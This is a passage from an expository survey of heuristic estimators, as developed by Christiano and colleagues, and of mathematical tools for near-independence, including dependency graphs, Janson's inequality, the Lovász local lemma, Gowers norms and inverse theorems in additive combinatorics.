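to the estimate. This is positive because s is less than 1, and the sum over all k is infinite. For s = 2/3 the estimate is about 59 after a million exchanges, while the true sum is typically within 3 of zero.

Knowing limits on the answer does not help either. Christiano and colleagues define a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1 by cutting off the long-run value of such a series at those limits. Someone who presents negative terms adding up to −100 forces the estimate close to −1, since the remaining terms are very unlikely to offset them. An opponent can then present enough positive terms to bring the total to 100 and the estimate close to 1, and the two can continue forever.

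Christiano and colleagues reply that G(X | Π) is still a reasonable belief when nobody has selected the arguments to mislead. If someone has, a careful reasoner should take the selection into account. For example, if an advocate has searched for the strongest argument for a high value and found only a weak one, that is evidence for a low value. A heuristic estimator cannot reason this way because it receives the arguments without information about where they came from.

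They also think the problem affects only badly behaved quantities, like these series, whose value depends on a delicate cancellation. Their own test requires an estimate to withstand every possible set of misleading arguments, so if a subtler form of cherry-picking worked on ordinary quantities, no estimator could pass. They say this would call the whole project into question. They have no definition of a well-behaved quantity, and the example with limits shows that provable bounds are not enough.

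### An estimator should not predict its own errors

The original list barely covers how estimates should change as arguments arrive. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues proposed the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which people assign probabilities to their beliefs and update them on new evidence. If someone expects future evidence to raise their estimate, they should raise it now.

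Their first formal version is called iterated estimation. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner estimate uses all the arguments, and the outer one is a prediction of the inner estimate based on only some of them. In the example of the twenty digits, the estimate with no arguments is 90. Computing the first digit, d, will change the estimate to d + 85.5. Before then, d could be anything from 0 to 9, so the average of the possible new estimates is 4.5 + 85.5, which is 90 again.

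A second property, error orthogonality, also rules out errors that can be predicted from the estimate of some other quantity X. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π, then

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is an estimate of X. If the two tended to rise and fall together, adding some multiple of the second to the estimate of Y would improve it.

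To test this on the digits, let X be the first digit, let Π and Π₁ both be the computation of that digit, and let Π₂ be empty, so that the outer estimator does not have access to the digit's value. The error in Y then comes entirely from the other nineteen digits, which have no known connection to the first, so the estimated product is zero, as required.

If Π is empty as well, Π₁ is no longer part of Π and the property does not apply. The estimate of Y is then 90, and its error depends on the first digit, because a higher digit makes the sum higher. The estimated product is 8.25, the variance of a random digit. This is not a flaw in the estimator, because it estimated Y without the computation that would have revealed the digit.

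An estimator could satisfy both properties trivially. For example, it could check whether the quantity it has to estimate has the form G(Y | Π), where Π contains all the arguments it has received, and if so output its current estimate of Y. This would satisfy iterated estimation without making any other estimate more sensible. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether this would still work for an estimator that must also satisfy linearity and respect for proofs. The properties are also hard to use in a search for an estimator, because even the simplest equation that follows from them contains the estimator's own code.

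### Accuracy over a distribution

To avoid nesting one estimate inside another, Christiano and colleagues next replaced the outer estimator with an ordinary average. They choose a probability distribution over many similar quantities Y and a predictor X, which is some easily computed number that may help to estimate Y. An estimator f is X-accurate if

E[(Y − f(Y))X] = 0,

where the average is over the distribution. This holds exactly when adding a multiple of X to f cannot reduce its average squared error. With X = 1, it means that f is right on average. An estimator is self-accurate if the condition holds when X is f itself, and then multiplying f by a constant cannot improve it.

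For example, let Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3b is right on average and self-accurate. But its error is 2a, and the average of 2a × a is 2, so it is not accurate with respect to a. Adding 2a to the estimator makes it accurate with respect to a and, in this case, gives the exact answer.

This suggests a general way to merge arguments. Each argument supplies a predictor, and linear regression finds the weighted sum of the predictors with the smallest average squared error. This sum is self-accurate and accurate with respect to every predictor. But finding the weights requires knowing how strongly the predictors are correlated with one another.

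Christiano and colleagues first tried this on products of normal variables. Given n jointly normal variables with mean zero and known covariances, the problem is to find the average of their product. For four variables, the answer is

C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃,

where C₁₂ is the covariance of the first and second variables, and so on. In general there is one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Twenty variables give more than 650 million terms, but some partial sums are easy to compute. If we divide the twenty variables into five groups of four and pair them only within groups, the sum is a product of five brackets like the expression above. It covers 243 terms.

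Each such partial sum is a reasonable predictor, and Christiano and colleagues asked how to merge two of them when the covariances are independent standard normals. The regression weights depend on how many terms the two partial sums share, and counting the shared terms is #P-hard. The proof turns any logical formula into a pair of partial sums. The first has a choice of pairings for whether each variable is true or false, and the second has a choice for each way of satisfying each clause. The terms they share correspond exactly to the formula's solutions.

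This rules out an efficient method for finding the exact regression weights, assuming that #P-hard problems are infeasible. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other kind of efficient merge is accurate either. Estimating the overlap by checking whether random terms from one sum are in the other gives good approximate weights unless the predictors are almost the same. If two huge sums differ by a single term, finding the difference takes exponentially many samples. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a modified form of regression would avoid this problem but lose self-accuracy.

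### The permanent of a matrix

Their other test was the permanent of an n × n matrix. The permanent is the sum of n! products, one for each way of choosing n entries with exactly one in each row and column, where each product multiplies the chosen entries together. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc, whereas the determinant is ad − bc. The determinant is easy to compute even for large matrices, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that the permanent is #P-hard, even if every entry is 0 or 1.

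Three independence assumptions lead to three estimates of the permanent of an n × n matrix, each equal to n! times a product of averages. For the row estimate, E_row, the product is of the n row averages, and for the column estimate, E_col, it is of the n column averages. For the matrix estimate, E_ms, it is the average of all the entries raised to the power n. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6) has permanent 12, and the three estimates are 13.5, 16 and 18, respectively.

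If the entries are independent standard normal numbers, the regression weights are known. The regression adds E_row and E_col in equal proportions and subtracts a multiple of E_ms, because the row and column estimates both contain the information in E_ms and adding them counts it twice.

But the result can be absurd. For a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight zeros, the row and column estimates are zero and the matrix estimate is slightly positive, so the regression gives a negative number. A matrix without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. Christiano and colleagues accept a bad first guess, but they expect an estimator to be able to correct it once someone points out the problem. They found no natural way to do this while keeping the estimator accurate. Switching to a fixed positive number whenever no entry is negative might satisfy the definitions, but it would discard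 all the information the three estimates give about the matrix.

For matrices without negative entries, a much more natural merge is E_row·E_col/E_ms, which follows the same reasoning as the one for Hamiltonian cycles. It is exact for any matrix of positive numbers whose rows are multiples of one another. For example, for the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), it gives the correct value, 13.5 × 16/18 = 12. Yet as far as the authors know, it is not accurate over any natural distribution of matrices. The definition of accuracy involves adding predictors, while this merge multiplies them.

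Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy is the wrong way to formalize unpredictable errors. This criterion rules out a sensible estimator of the permanent and favours one that gives impossible answers. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of distribution, whereas a heuristic estimator should need only a quantity and some arguments. They still believe the principle of unpredictable errors is right, but have no formal version that satisfies them. In its summary of the work, ARC describes linearity and respect for proofs as the two properties that "have stood the test of time".

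The permanent is also central to a recent result about exact computation. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that November. The theorem rules out polynomial-size arithmetic circuits for the permanent, so the size of any circuit that computes the exact permanent of every n × n matrix of ordinary numbers using only additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of n.

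An estimator does not have to be exact, so the theorem has no bearing on how good a guess E_row is. E_row takes only about n² additions and multiplications. In the early 2000s, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found an efficient randomized method that approximates the permanent as closely as desired when no entry is negative, so ARC's summary is too broad in stating that the permanent cannot even be approximated efficiently. For positive semidefinite matrices, however, even an approximation within a factor of about e^(0.577n) is NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve many other problems that seem infeasible.

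### Logical induction

Accuracy depends on an estimator's performance over many similar quantities. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses past performance in another way. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every logical statement, such as the claim that the trillionth digit of π is 7. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, the inductor receives a new proof each day. It combines the predictions of many algorithms and gives more weight to those whose predictions the proofs have confirmed.

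A logical inductor can therefore learn from experience which methods work, but it does not evaluate the content of an argument. Seeing the heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture would not by itself change the probability it assigns to the conjecture. Christiano and colleagues expect that it would come to trust such arguments after seeing many of them make good predictions. They too trust heuristic arguments partly because such arguments have often been right. Logical induction might help set standards for judging a heuristic estimator, but it does not supply rules for weighing a new argument on its merits.

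## When near-independence can be proved

In some problems, mathematicians can prove that treating events as independent gives nearly the right answer. The main tools come from the probabilistic method, which Paul Erdős pioneered in the 1940s. To prove that an object with some property exists, mathematicians show that a randomly built object has the property with probability above zero.

A common example is the random graph on n vertices, in which an edge joins each pair of vertices with probability p, independently of the other pairs. Three vertices form a triangle if all three edges between them are present. Two possible triangles without a common edge depend on different pairs of vertices, so they are exactly independent. If two possible triangles share an edge and one appears, the other needs only two more edges, so the two are not independent.

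### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph has a point for each event and a link between two events whenever the same random choice affects both. In a random graph with 100 vertices, for example, each event could be the appearance of a particular triangle. There are 161,700 possible triangles, and each is linked to the 291 others that share an edge with it, less than 0.2% of the total.

Zhao (2022), in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, warns that it is not enough to test the events in pairs and link only the pairs that are not independent. Suppose we toss three fair coins and consider three events: "coins 1 and 2 match", "coins 1 and 3 match" and "coins 2 and 3 match". Each has probability one half, and learning that one pair matches does not change the probability that another pair does. If all three events were independent, the chance that no pair matches would be one in eight. But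 the true chance is zero, because a coin has only two sides and so at least one pair must match.

In a valid dependency graph, each event is therefore independent of every combination of the events it isn't linked to. Linking all events that depend on the same random choice guarantees this. In the coin example, this rule links all three events.

### The second moment method

Let X be the number of events that happen, such as the number of triangles in a random graph. Its average, E[X], is usually easy to compute because it is the sum of the events' probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. If E[X] is close to zero, X is almost certainly zero, since the probability that X is at least 1 can't exceed E[X]. But a large E[X] does not guarantee that X is likely to be positive.

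For example, take four vertices with all six edges between them, and add a seventh edge from one of the four to a fifth vertex. The expected number of copies of this shape in a random graph is about n⁵p⁷/6. If p = n^(−0.69), this equals n^(0.17)/6, which grows without limit as n grows. But every copy contains four vertices with all six edges between them, and the expected number of such sets is about n⁴p⁶/24, or n^(−0.14)/24, which shrinks to zero. So a large graph almost certainly contains no copy of the shape.

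With a trillion vertices, the average number of copies is about 18, but the chance that even one exists is less than one in a thousand. If the copies were independent, the chance of finding none would be less than one in 80 million. The average is so high because the rare graphs that contain any copies contain a great many. When such a graph has four vertices that are all joined to one another, each of the four has about 5,200 other edges, and each of those edges completes a copy, which gives about 21,000 copies in total.

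The second moment method guards against this by also taking into account the variance, which is the average squared distance of X from E[X]. The method rests on the inequality

P(X = 0) ≤ Var(X)/E[X]².

When X is 0, its squared distance from the average is E[X]², so the variance is at least P(X = 0) times E[X]².

The variance of X is the sum of the variances of the individual events plus twice the covariance of each pair. Pairs without a link have zero covariance, so we only need to examine the linked pairs. For triangles, the variance becomes negligible compared with E[X]² once p is much larger than 1/n, which proves that a triangle almost surely exists. For the foursome with an extra edge, the variance in the trillion-vertex graph is more than a thousand times E[X]². The bound is then far above 1, so it correctly gives no proof that one exists.

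Béla Bollobás found the general rule in 1981. For any fixed shape, let m be the highest ratio of edges to vertices in any part of it. Copies of the shape almost surely exist if p is much larger than n^(−1/m), and almost surely do not if p is much smaller. The foursome with an extra edge has 7/5 edges per vertex, but the foursome alone has 6/4. The threshold is therefore n^(−2/3) rather than the n^(−5/7) given by the whole shape's ratio, and n^(−0.69) lies between the two. Above the threshold, the number of copies is almost surely close to its average.

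### Janson's inequality

The second moment method can prove that a count is unlikely to be zero, but its upper bound on that chance is often far too high. For example, in a random graph with n = 100 vertices and edge probability p = 0.02, each possible triangle appears with probability p³, or 8 in a million, so the average number of triangles is about 1.29. The variance is about 1.44, and the method shows only that the chance of no triangles is at most 0.86. If the 161,700 possible triangles appeared independently, the chance would be (1 − p³)^161,700, or about 0.274.

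An inequality that Svante Janson discovered in 1987 proves that this guess is nearly right. It applies when each event requires a particular set of independent coins all to land heads. Mousset, Noever and colleagues (2017), in *On the probability of nonexistence in binomial subsets*, give it in the form

P(X = 0) ≤ exp(−E[X] + Δ),

where Δ adds up, over all linked pairs of events, the probability that both happen. Two triangles with a common edge have five edges altogether, so both appear with probability p⁵. There are about 23.5 million such pairs, which makes Δ about 0.075. The chance of no triangle is therefore at most 0.296.

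It is also at least 0.274. Learning that one triangle is missing makes it more likely that some of its edges are missing, which can only make other triangles less likely. The Harris inequality makes this precise and implies that the independence estimate is never too high.

One way to prove Janson's inequality is to go through the possible triangles one at a time and ask how likely each is to appear, given that none of the earlier ones did. Earlier triangles that share no edge with the new one don't affect this probability on their own. Those that do share an edge can lower it, but by no more than the sum of the probabilities that each of them appears together with the new triangle. Multiplying the conditional probabilities that each triangle fails to appear gives the bound, and each pair of triangles that share an edge enters the exponent exactly once.

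Mousset and colleagues obtain a sharper estimate by also considering larger groups of events. They replace the exponent −E[X] + Δ with −κ₁ + κ₂ − κ₃ + ..., where κ₁ is E[X] and κₖ is the sum of the joint cumulants of all connected groups of k events in the dependency graph. A joint cumulant is the part of a joint average that smaller groups of the same variables do not account for. It is zero for any group that splits into two independent parts, so unconnected groups add nothing to the sum. In the example, κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ are about 1.294, 0.074 and 0.007, so the estimated chance of no triangle is about 0.293.

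The range widens as the triangles overlap more. With p = 0.1, the average is 162 triangles but Δ is 235, so the bound above exceeds 1 and is useless. Another version of Janson's inequality replaces the exponent with −E[X]²/(E[X] + 2Δ), and shows that the chance of no triangle is at most about 10⁻¹⁸. The second moment method shows only that it is at most about 2%. In *The lower tail*, Janson and Warnke (2014) say that Janson's inequality is usually a one-sided exponential version of the inequality behind the second moment method. The independence estimate is now about 10⁻⁷⁰, and the true chance could be anywhere between that and 10⁻¹⁸.

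For large n, the behaviour changes when p is around n^(−1/2), where the expected number of triangles becomes comparable to the number of edges. A graph can then most easily avoid triangles by changing its overall arrangement of edges. In *The lower tail of triangle counts in sparse random graphs*, Huang and Li (2026) worked out what happens when p is well above n^(−1/2) but still small, for random graphs that happen to have at most a fixed fraction of the expected number of triangles.

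If the fraction is above about 0.92%, such a graph typically looks like an ordinary random graph with fewer edges. Below 0.92%, its vertices divide into two groups of equal size, and nearly all the edges run between the groups. Those edges cannot form triangles on their own, so the graph can keep more of them. A typical graph has about 21% of the usual number of edges just above the threshold and about 43% just below it. No list of overlapping triangles would reveal the two groups, but once we know them, we can again approximate the graph with independent edges, using one probability inside the groups and another between them.

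### The Lovász local lemma

Erdős and László Lovász published the local lemma in 1975. It concerns a collection of bad events that one wants to avoid all at once. Suppose that each has probability at most p, and that each has links to at most d others in a dependency graph. If

e·p·(d + 1) ≤ 1,

where e is 2.718..., then there is a positive probability that none of them happens. The number of events does not matter.

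For example, suppose a logical formula has many clauses, each of which mentions 10 variables and is false for exactly one of the 1,024 ways to set them. If every variable is set by a coin toss, each clause is false with probability 1/1,024. Two clauses have a link if they share a variable. The condition then requires d + 1 to be at most 1,024/e, or about 376.7. So if each clause shares variables with at most 375 others, some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Adding up the clauses' probabilities of being false would prove this only for formulas with fewer than 1,024 clauses.

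The proof shows that learning that other clauses are true never raises the probability that a given clause is false above 1/(d + 1). It works by induction on the number of other clauses. Clauses without a link to the given one have no effect by themselves, so we can condition on them first and then on the linked clauses. By the induction hypothesis, each linked clause is true with probability at least 1 − 1/(d + 1), even given that the clauses before it are true. There are at most d linked clauses, so they are all true with probability greater than 1/e. Conditioning on an event of that probability can multiply another probability by at most e, so the given clause is false with probability at most e·p, which is at most 1/(d + 1).

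It follows that m clauses are all true with probability at least (1 − 1/(d + 1))ᵐ. For a million clauses with 375 links each, this lower bound is about 10⁻¹¹⁵⁷, while assuming independence would give about 10⁻⁴²⁴. The lemma therefore proves that a solution exists without giving a good estimate of how common solutions are. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) includes Joel Spencer's description of the lemma as able to prove the existence of a needle in a haystack.

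For a long time nobody knew an efficient general method for finding the satisfying assignments that the Lovász Local Lemma proves exist. József Beck found a method in 1991, but Moser (2008) notes in *A constructive proof of the Lovász Local Lemma* that it allowed each clause to share variables with only about 2^(k/48) others, where k is the number of variables per clause. The lemma itself allows about 2ᵏ/e. Moser and Tardos (2009) closed the gap in *A constructive proof of the general Lovász Local Lemma* with a simple algorithm. It sets every variable at random, then, as long as some clause is false, picks any false clause and sets its variables at random again.

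New values can make neighbouring clauses false, so it is not obvious that the process ever stops. Moser and Tardos proved that the expected number of repairs is at most m/d, which is about 2,700 for the million clauses above. They build a tree for each repair by tracing it back through the earlier repairs that share variables with it. Every repair in the tree used fresh coin flips, so the probability that a particular tree occurs is at most the product of its clauses' probabilities of being false. The limit on links keeps the number of possible trees small enough that these probabilities have a finite sum.

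### Fixed objects

In all three theorems, each link in the dependency graph makes the result weaker or harder to apply. In the second moment method, the covariance of the two linked events adds to the variance. In Janson's inequality, the probability that both events happen adds to the exponent. In the local lemma, each extra link lowers the probability that the bad events may have. The theorems are useful only when the total effect of the links is small, and applying them requires first knowing where the links are.

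Near-independence is easy to prove in a random graph because independent coin flips determine the whole graph. No such coin flips determine the primes. One can pick a number x below N at random, but every event about x, including "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime", then depends on that one choice, so the dependency graph links all of them.

The second moment method can work without exact independence, because it needs only the covariances to be small. The events "x is divisible by 3" and "x is divisible by 5" have a covariance of at most 1/N in size, and the same bound holds for any two different primes. Such estimates lead to the Hardy–Ramanujan theorem, which Zhao includes among the applications of the method. The theorem implies that most numbers near N have about ln ln N different prime factors. But the method doesn't help count twin primes, because finding the covariance of "x is prime"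 and "x + 2 is prime" is as hard as counting them.

Christiano and colleagues also ask whether any 256-bit input makes SHA-256 output 256 zeros. If the outputs for different inputs behave independently, the chance that one does is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The true answer is already fixed, like the digits of √101, and picking the input at random would not make the local lemma apply. Every output bit depends on all of the input, so each is linked to the other 255, and the lemma would require each bit to be 1 with a probability of at most 0.14%, whereas the heuristic estimate is one half.

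In a random graph whose edges are chosen independently, we can prove that the appearances of two triangles are independent if they share no edge. With two facts about the primes or SHA-256, an apparent lack of connection may mean only that nobody has noticed one, but a heuristic estimator still has to give an answer. The edges of a large fixed graph aren't random, but regularity and counting lemmas can partly make up for this by showing that much of any such graph behaves as if it were random.

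## Splitting an object into structure and randomness

Additive combinatorics studies patterns in sets of numbers, such as evenly spaced members, often when nothing is known about the set except its size. Because the set is fixed rather than random, mathematicians measure how closely it resembles a random one. They write it as the sum of a structured part, a pseudorandom part and a small error, and then ignore the pseudorandom part when counting patterns. "Pseudorandom" here means having almost no correlation with any structure on a chosen list, which is a weaker requirement than in cryptography.

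The central example is Szemerédi's 1975 theorem that any set containing a fixed positive share of the whole numbers contains arithmetic progressions of every length. An arithmetic progression is a run of equally spaced numbers, such as 5, 8, 11, 14. Tao points out in *The dichotomy between structure and randomness, arithmetic progressions, and the primes* that the reason differs from set to set. A random set contains progressions because each one has some chance of falling inside it. The set of numbers n for which √2·n is just above a whole number contains them because it almost repeats at regular intervals. A proof has to cover both kinds of set and all mixtures of the two.

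### A formula for three-term progressions

Let A be a set of numbers modulo N, where N is odd and counting wraps round from N − 1 to 0. The density α is the share of the N numbers that belong to A. For random x and d, if membership of x, x + d and x + 2d were independent, all three would be in A with probability α³. In *Finding arithmetic progressions in dense sets of integers*, Peluse (2025) derives an exact formula for the true probability, T.

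The formula uses waves, where the wave of frequency t is the function e^(2πitx/N), which goes round the unit circle t times as x runs through the N numbers. Let 1_A(x) be 1 if x is in A and 0 otherwise. The Fourier coefficient c(t) is the average of 1_A(x)e^(−2πitx/N) over all x, and it measures how strongly A correlates with the wave of frequency t. In particular, c(0) = α. Multiplying each wave by its coefficient and adding the results gives back 1_A.

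T is the average of 1_A(x)·1_A(x + d)·1_A(x + 2d). Replacing each factor with its sum of waves produces terms of the form c(r)c(s)c(t), each multiplied by the average of

e^(2πi[(r + s + t)x + (s + 2t)d]/N).

This average is 1 if r + s + t and s + 2t are both zero modulo N, and otherwise it is 0. The only surviving terms have r = t and s = −2t, so

T = α³ + the sum of c(t)²c(−2t) over all t other than 0.

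The first term is the estimate that the presumption of independence gives, and the sum is the correction. The correction's size is at most α times the largest |c(t)| in the sum, so if the estimate is badly wrong, A must correlate with at least one wave. If A has no three-term progressions, T counts only the trivial cases with d = 0, and some |c(t)| in the sum must be at least α²/2 once N is at least 2/α².

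For example, suppose A is an interval covering a quarter of the circle. Assuming independence gives T = 1/64. The two ends of the progression are both in A with probability 1/16. Since N is odd, the middle term must be the one number halfway between them modulo N. When both ends are in A, this number is the ordinary midpoint half the time, which is also in A. Otherwise it is on the opposite side of the circle, outside A. So T is about 1/32, twice the estimate from independence.

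Nearly all of the extra 1/64, or 0.0156, comes from the Fourier terms for t = 1 and t = −1, which are large because A lies on one side of the circle. For an interval centred on 0, c(t) is about sin(πt/4)/(πt), so c(1) and c(−1) are about 0.225, while c(2) and c(−2) are about 0.159. The terms for t = 1 and t = −1 therefore add 2 × 0.225² × 0.159, or about 0.0161, slightly more than the gap. The terms for t = 3 and t = −3 subtract 0.0006, and even frequencies contribute almost nothing. As N grows, the full correction tends to exactly 1/64.

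Klaus Roth used this kind of argument in 1953 to prove the three-term case of Szemerédi's theorem. If A has too few progressions, it correlates with a wave. The range can be cut into long progressions on which that wave is nearly constant, and A is denser than average on at least one of them. Repeating the argument there raises the density again. The density cannot exceed 1, so the argument eventually reaches a piece on which A looks random enough to contain a progression.

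### Gowers norms

Waves are not enough for four-term progressions. Peluse's example is the set of numbers n for which the fractional part of √2·n² is at most 1/1,000. Its density is 1/1,000, and its correlation with every wave of non-zero frequency vanishes as the range grows. Independence predicts that a random four-term progression lies in the set with probability 10⁻¹². However,

x² − 3(x + d)² + 3(x + 2d)² − (x + 3d)² = 0

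for every x and d, so the first three fractional parts determine the fourth. If the first three are at most 1/1,000, then √2·(x + 3d)² is within 0.004 of a whole number, and x + 3d belongs to the set about 30% of the time. The set has about 300 times as many four-term progressions as predicted.

In the late 1990s the mathematician Timothy Gowers introduced a family of norms that detect structure of this sort. Let f = 1_A − α, so that f averages zero. The U² norm of f is the fourth root of the average, over all x, h and k, of

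f(x)·f(x + h)·f(x + k)·f(x + h + k).

The four points are the corners of a parallelogram. The U³ norm adds a third step, l, and is the eighth root of the average product of the values of f at the eight corners x, x + h, x + k, x + l, x + h + k, x + h + l, x + k + l and x + h + k + l. When f takes complex values, as a wave does, the definitions use the complex conjugate of f's value at corners an odd number of steps from x.

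For a large random set, both norms are close to zero. The fourth power of the U² norm equals the sum of |c(t)|⁴ over all non-zero t, so this norm detects only waves. The interval's U² norm is about 0.28. The quadratic wave e^(2πix²/N) has a U² norm of only N^(−1/4), but its U³ norm is 1 because the quadratic terms cancel over the eight corners. This is the largest possible value for a function of size at most 1.

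The true probability for three-term progressions differs from α³ by at most the U² norm of f. For four-term progressions, it differs from α⁴ by at most twice the U³ norm, provided N is not divisible by 2 or 3. Each additional term requires the next norm in the family.

### Inverse theorems

An inverse theorem identifies the structures that make a norm large. For U², if f has size at most 1 and its U² norm is at least δ, then f has correlation at least δ² with some wave.

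A function with a large U³ norm need not correlate with a quadratic wave. For example, the wave whose angle at n is √2·n times the integer part of √3·n also has a large U³ norm. Every function with a large U³ norm does correlate with a nilsequence, which follows a point moving by a fixed rule through a particular kind of curved space, called a nilmanifold, and records a continuous function of its position. The simplest nilsequences are ordinary waves, for which the space is a circle and the point moves by equal steps. Ben Green and Tao proved this result, the inverse theorem for U³, in 2008, and in 2012 they and Tamar Ziegler proved it for all the higher norms. Conversely, correlation with a nilsequence of the right degree forces the norm to be large.

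The inverse theorem limits the dimension and complexity of the space and how fast the recorded function can vary. These limits depend on δ and the norm, but not on N. Without them, the theorem would be trivial. Peluse shows that every function on the numbers from 1 to N would then be a nilsequence, so any set would count as its own explanation.

### Removing structure piece by piece

Finding one correlation is the first step towards a full decomposition. *Structure and randomness in combinatorics* (Tao, 2007) gives a general argument that works for any list of structured functions of size at most 1. The argument starts with a function f whose average square, called its energy, is at most 1. If f has a correlation of at least ε with a function on the list, we subtract the multiple of that function that best fits f. By Pythagoras's theorem, this lowers the energy by at least ε². We repeat this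 on the remainder, so the process must stop after at most 1/ε² steps, leaving a pseudorandom remainder.

This simple version is often too weak for counting patterns, because errors from the remainder can outweigh what is known about a structured part with so many pieces. A stronger version allows a small extra error so that the remainder can be as pseudorandom as one likes relative to the number of pieces, but that number can become enormous.

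Szemerédi's regularity lemma is the equivalent for graphs. It divides the vertices of any graph into a limited number of groups so that the edges between most pairs of groups look random. In such a pair, if we take a reasonably large subset of each group, the share of vertex pairs joined by an edge is within ε of the share for the whole groups. A counting lemma then estimates the number of triangles. If the edge densities between three groups are p, q and r, a fraction of about pqr of the triples with one vertex in each group are triangles.

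For example, suppose the vertices form two equal groups, with no edges inside either group and half of the possible edges between them, chosen at random. About a quarter of all pairs have an edge, so if we assume independence, we expect about 1/64 of all triples to be triangles. There are none, because two of any three vertices are in the same group. Once we know the groups, we can use a density of 0 for pairs within a group and 1/2 for pairs between groups. Multiplying the densities of the three pairs in any triple then gives 0, which is correct.

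The bound on the number of groups depends only on ε, but it is a tower of powers, 2^(2^(2^...)), whose height grows as ε shrinks. Gowers proved in 1997 that some graphs need a tower-sized number of groups. A tower of five 2s has 19,729 digits. The lemma is no help for a graph with fewer vertices than the bound, because putting every vertex in its own group already satisfies it.

### Progressions in the primes

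Szemerédi's theorem does not apply directly to the primes, because their density tends to zero. In 2004 Green and Tao worked around this and proved that the primes contain arithmetic progressions of every length.

Their proof begins by removing the obvious structure. Let W be the product of all primes up to some bound, and let b be a number that shares no factor with W. They then study the numbers n for which Wn + b is prime, rather than the primes. Divisibility by small primes no longer makes some values of n more likely than others to qualify, so this step has the same purpose as the Hardy–Littlewood correction to the Cramér model.

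The next step is to treat the primes as a positive share of a larger set, the "almost primes", which have no small prime factors. Number theorists can calculate correlations among almost primes well enough to show that this larger set is pseudorandom. Green and Tao then split a weighted version of the primes into a bounded function with a positive average and a pseudorandom remainder. Szemerédi's theorem guarantees many progressions in the bounded part, and the remainder changes the count too little to cancel them.

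In this proof, Green and Tao defined structure indirectly, as whatever is nearly uncorrelated with every pseudorandom function, so the proof does not identify the structured part. This was enough to prove that many progressions exist, but not to confirm the number that Hardy and Littlewood predicted. To confirm that number, Green and Tao later had to show that the primes, once corrected for small divisors, do not correlate with any nilsequence. The inverse theorem ensures that no other kind of structure could make the prediction wrong.

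### Better bounds

Roth's argument shows that every subset of {1, ..., N} with density α contains a three-term progression when ln N is at least exponential in 1/α. Zander Kelley and Raghu Meka reduced the required ln N to about the 12th power of ln(1/α) in *Strong Bounds for 3-Progressions* (2023). Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask lowered the power to 9 in *An improvement to the Kelley-Meka bounds on three-term arithmetic progressions* (2023), and Raghavan lowered it to roughly 6 in *Improved Bounds for 3-Progressions* (2026). The power cannot be less than 2, because of sets that Felix Behrend constructed in 1946.

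Kelley and Meka looked at how often each difference occurs between two members of A, rather than starting from a single large Fourier coefficient. If A has too few progressions, some differences occur more often than expected, which leads to a structured piece on which A is denser by a fixed factor. About ln(1/α) such steps are enough, far fewer than Roth needed.

The first proofs of the inverse theorems for the higher norms gave no explicit bounds. In 2018 Freddie Manners proved that a norm of δ guarantees a correlation that is at worst doubly exponentially small in 1/δ. Leng, Sah and Sawhney improved the guarantee to about e^(−(ln 1/δ)^C), where C depends only on the norm, in *Quasipolynomial bounds on the inverse theorem for the Gowers Uˢ⁺¹[N]-norm* (2024). In *Improved Bounds for Szemerédi's Theorem* (2024), they used this result to improve the bounds for progressions of five or more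 terms for the first time since 2001. *A quasipolynomial inverse theorem for the Uᵏ(F_pⁿ) norm in the high characteristic* (2026) extends bounds of this kind to lists of n numbers modulo a prime p, if p is large enough for the norm.

The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem is a similar result about sums. Let A be a set of n-bit strings, added bit by bit modulo 2. If A is a small random set, nearly all the sums of two members are different, but if A is a subspace, meaning a non-empty set closed under addition, every sum is already in A. Katalin Marton conjectured that if there are at most K times as many sums as members, then A can be covered by at most CKᵈ shifted copies of one subspace no larger than A, where C and d are fixed constants. Gowers, Green and colleagues, in *On a conjecture of Marton*, proved this with d = 12, and Liao (2024), in *Improved Exponent for Marton's Conjecture in F₂ⁿ*,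 lowered d to 9. Raghavan (2025), in *Improved Bounds for the Freiman-Ruzsa Theorem*, proved a bound just short of polynomial for sets in any commutative group, where structures more general than subspaces are needed.

These theorems prove that a structure exists, but finding it is a separate problem. *Classical and Quantum Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Algorithms* (Arunachalam, Castro-Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable subspace for bit strings.

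### Inverse theorems as explanations

Christiano and colleagues connect their work to the idea that every mathematical quantity has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. Inverse theorems prove a version of this for certain patterns. If the number of progressions in a set is far from what independence predicts, a structure of bounded complexity from a known list explains the difference. If the set correlates with no such structure, the prediction is approximately correct.

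The guarantee covers only patterns with at least two free variables, such as x and d, and the pattern x, x + 2 has only one. Suppose we toss a coin for each number to decide whether it goes into a set R, and let A contain every x in R for which x + 2 is not in R. A has density 1/4, so independence would put both x and x + 2 in A for one x in 16, but this never happens. Yet every Gowers norm of 1_A − 1/4 tends to zero as the range grows, because the corners of a random parallelogram are hardly ever 2 apart. The missing pairs have a simple explanation, but no nilsequence expresses it. For the same reason, the inverse theorems don't help with twin primes.

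General computations are a harder case. Tao noted in 2007 that computational notions of structure seem to fit the framework, but that applications had used much simpler ones. In 2009 Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved a decomposition in which the list consists of all circuits up to a given size. This does not help estimate how often a particular circuit outputs 1, because that circuit is already on the list and so the structured part can be the circuit itself. Similarly, any set is its own explanation when nilsequences can be arbitrarily complicated.

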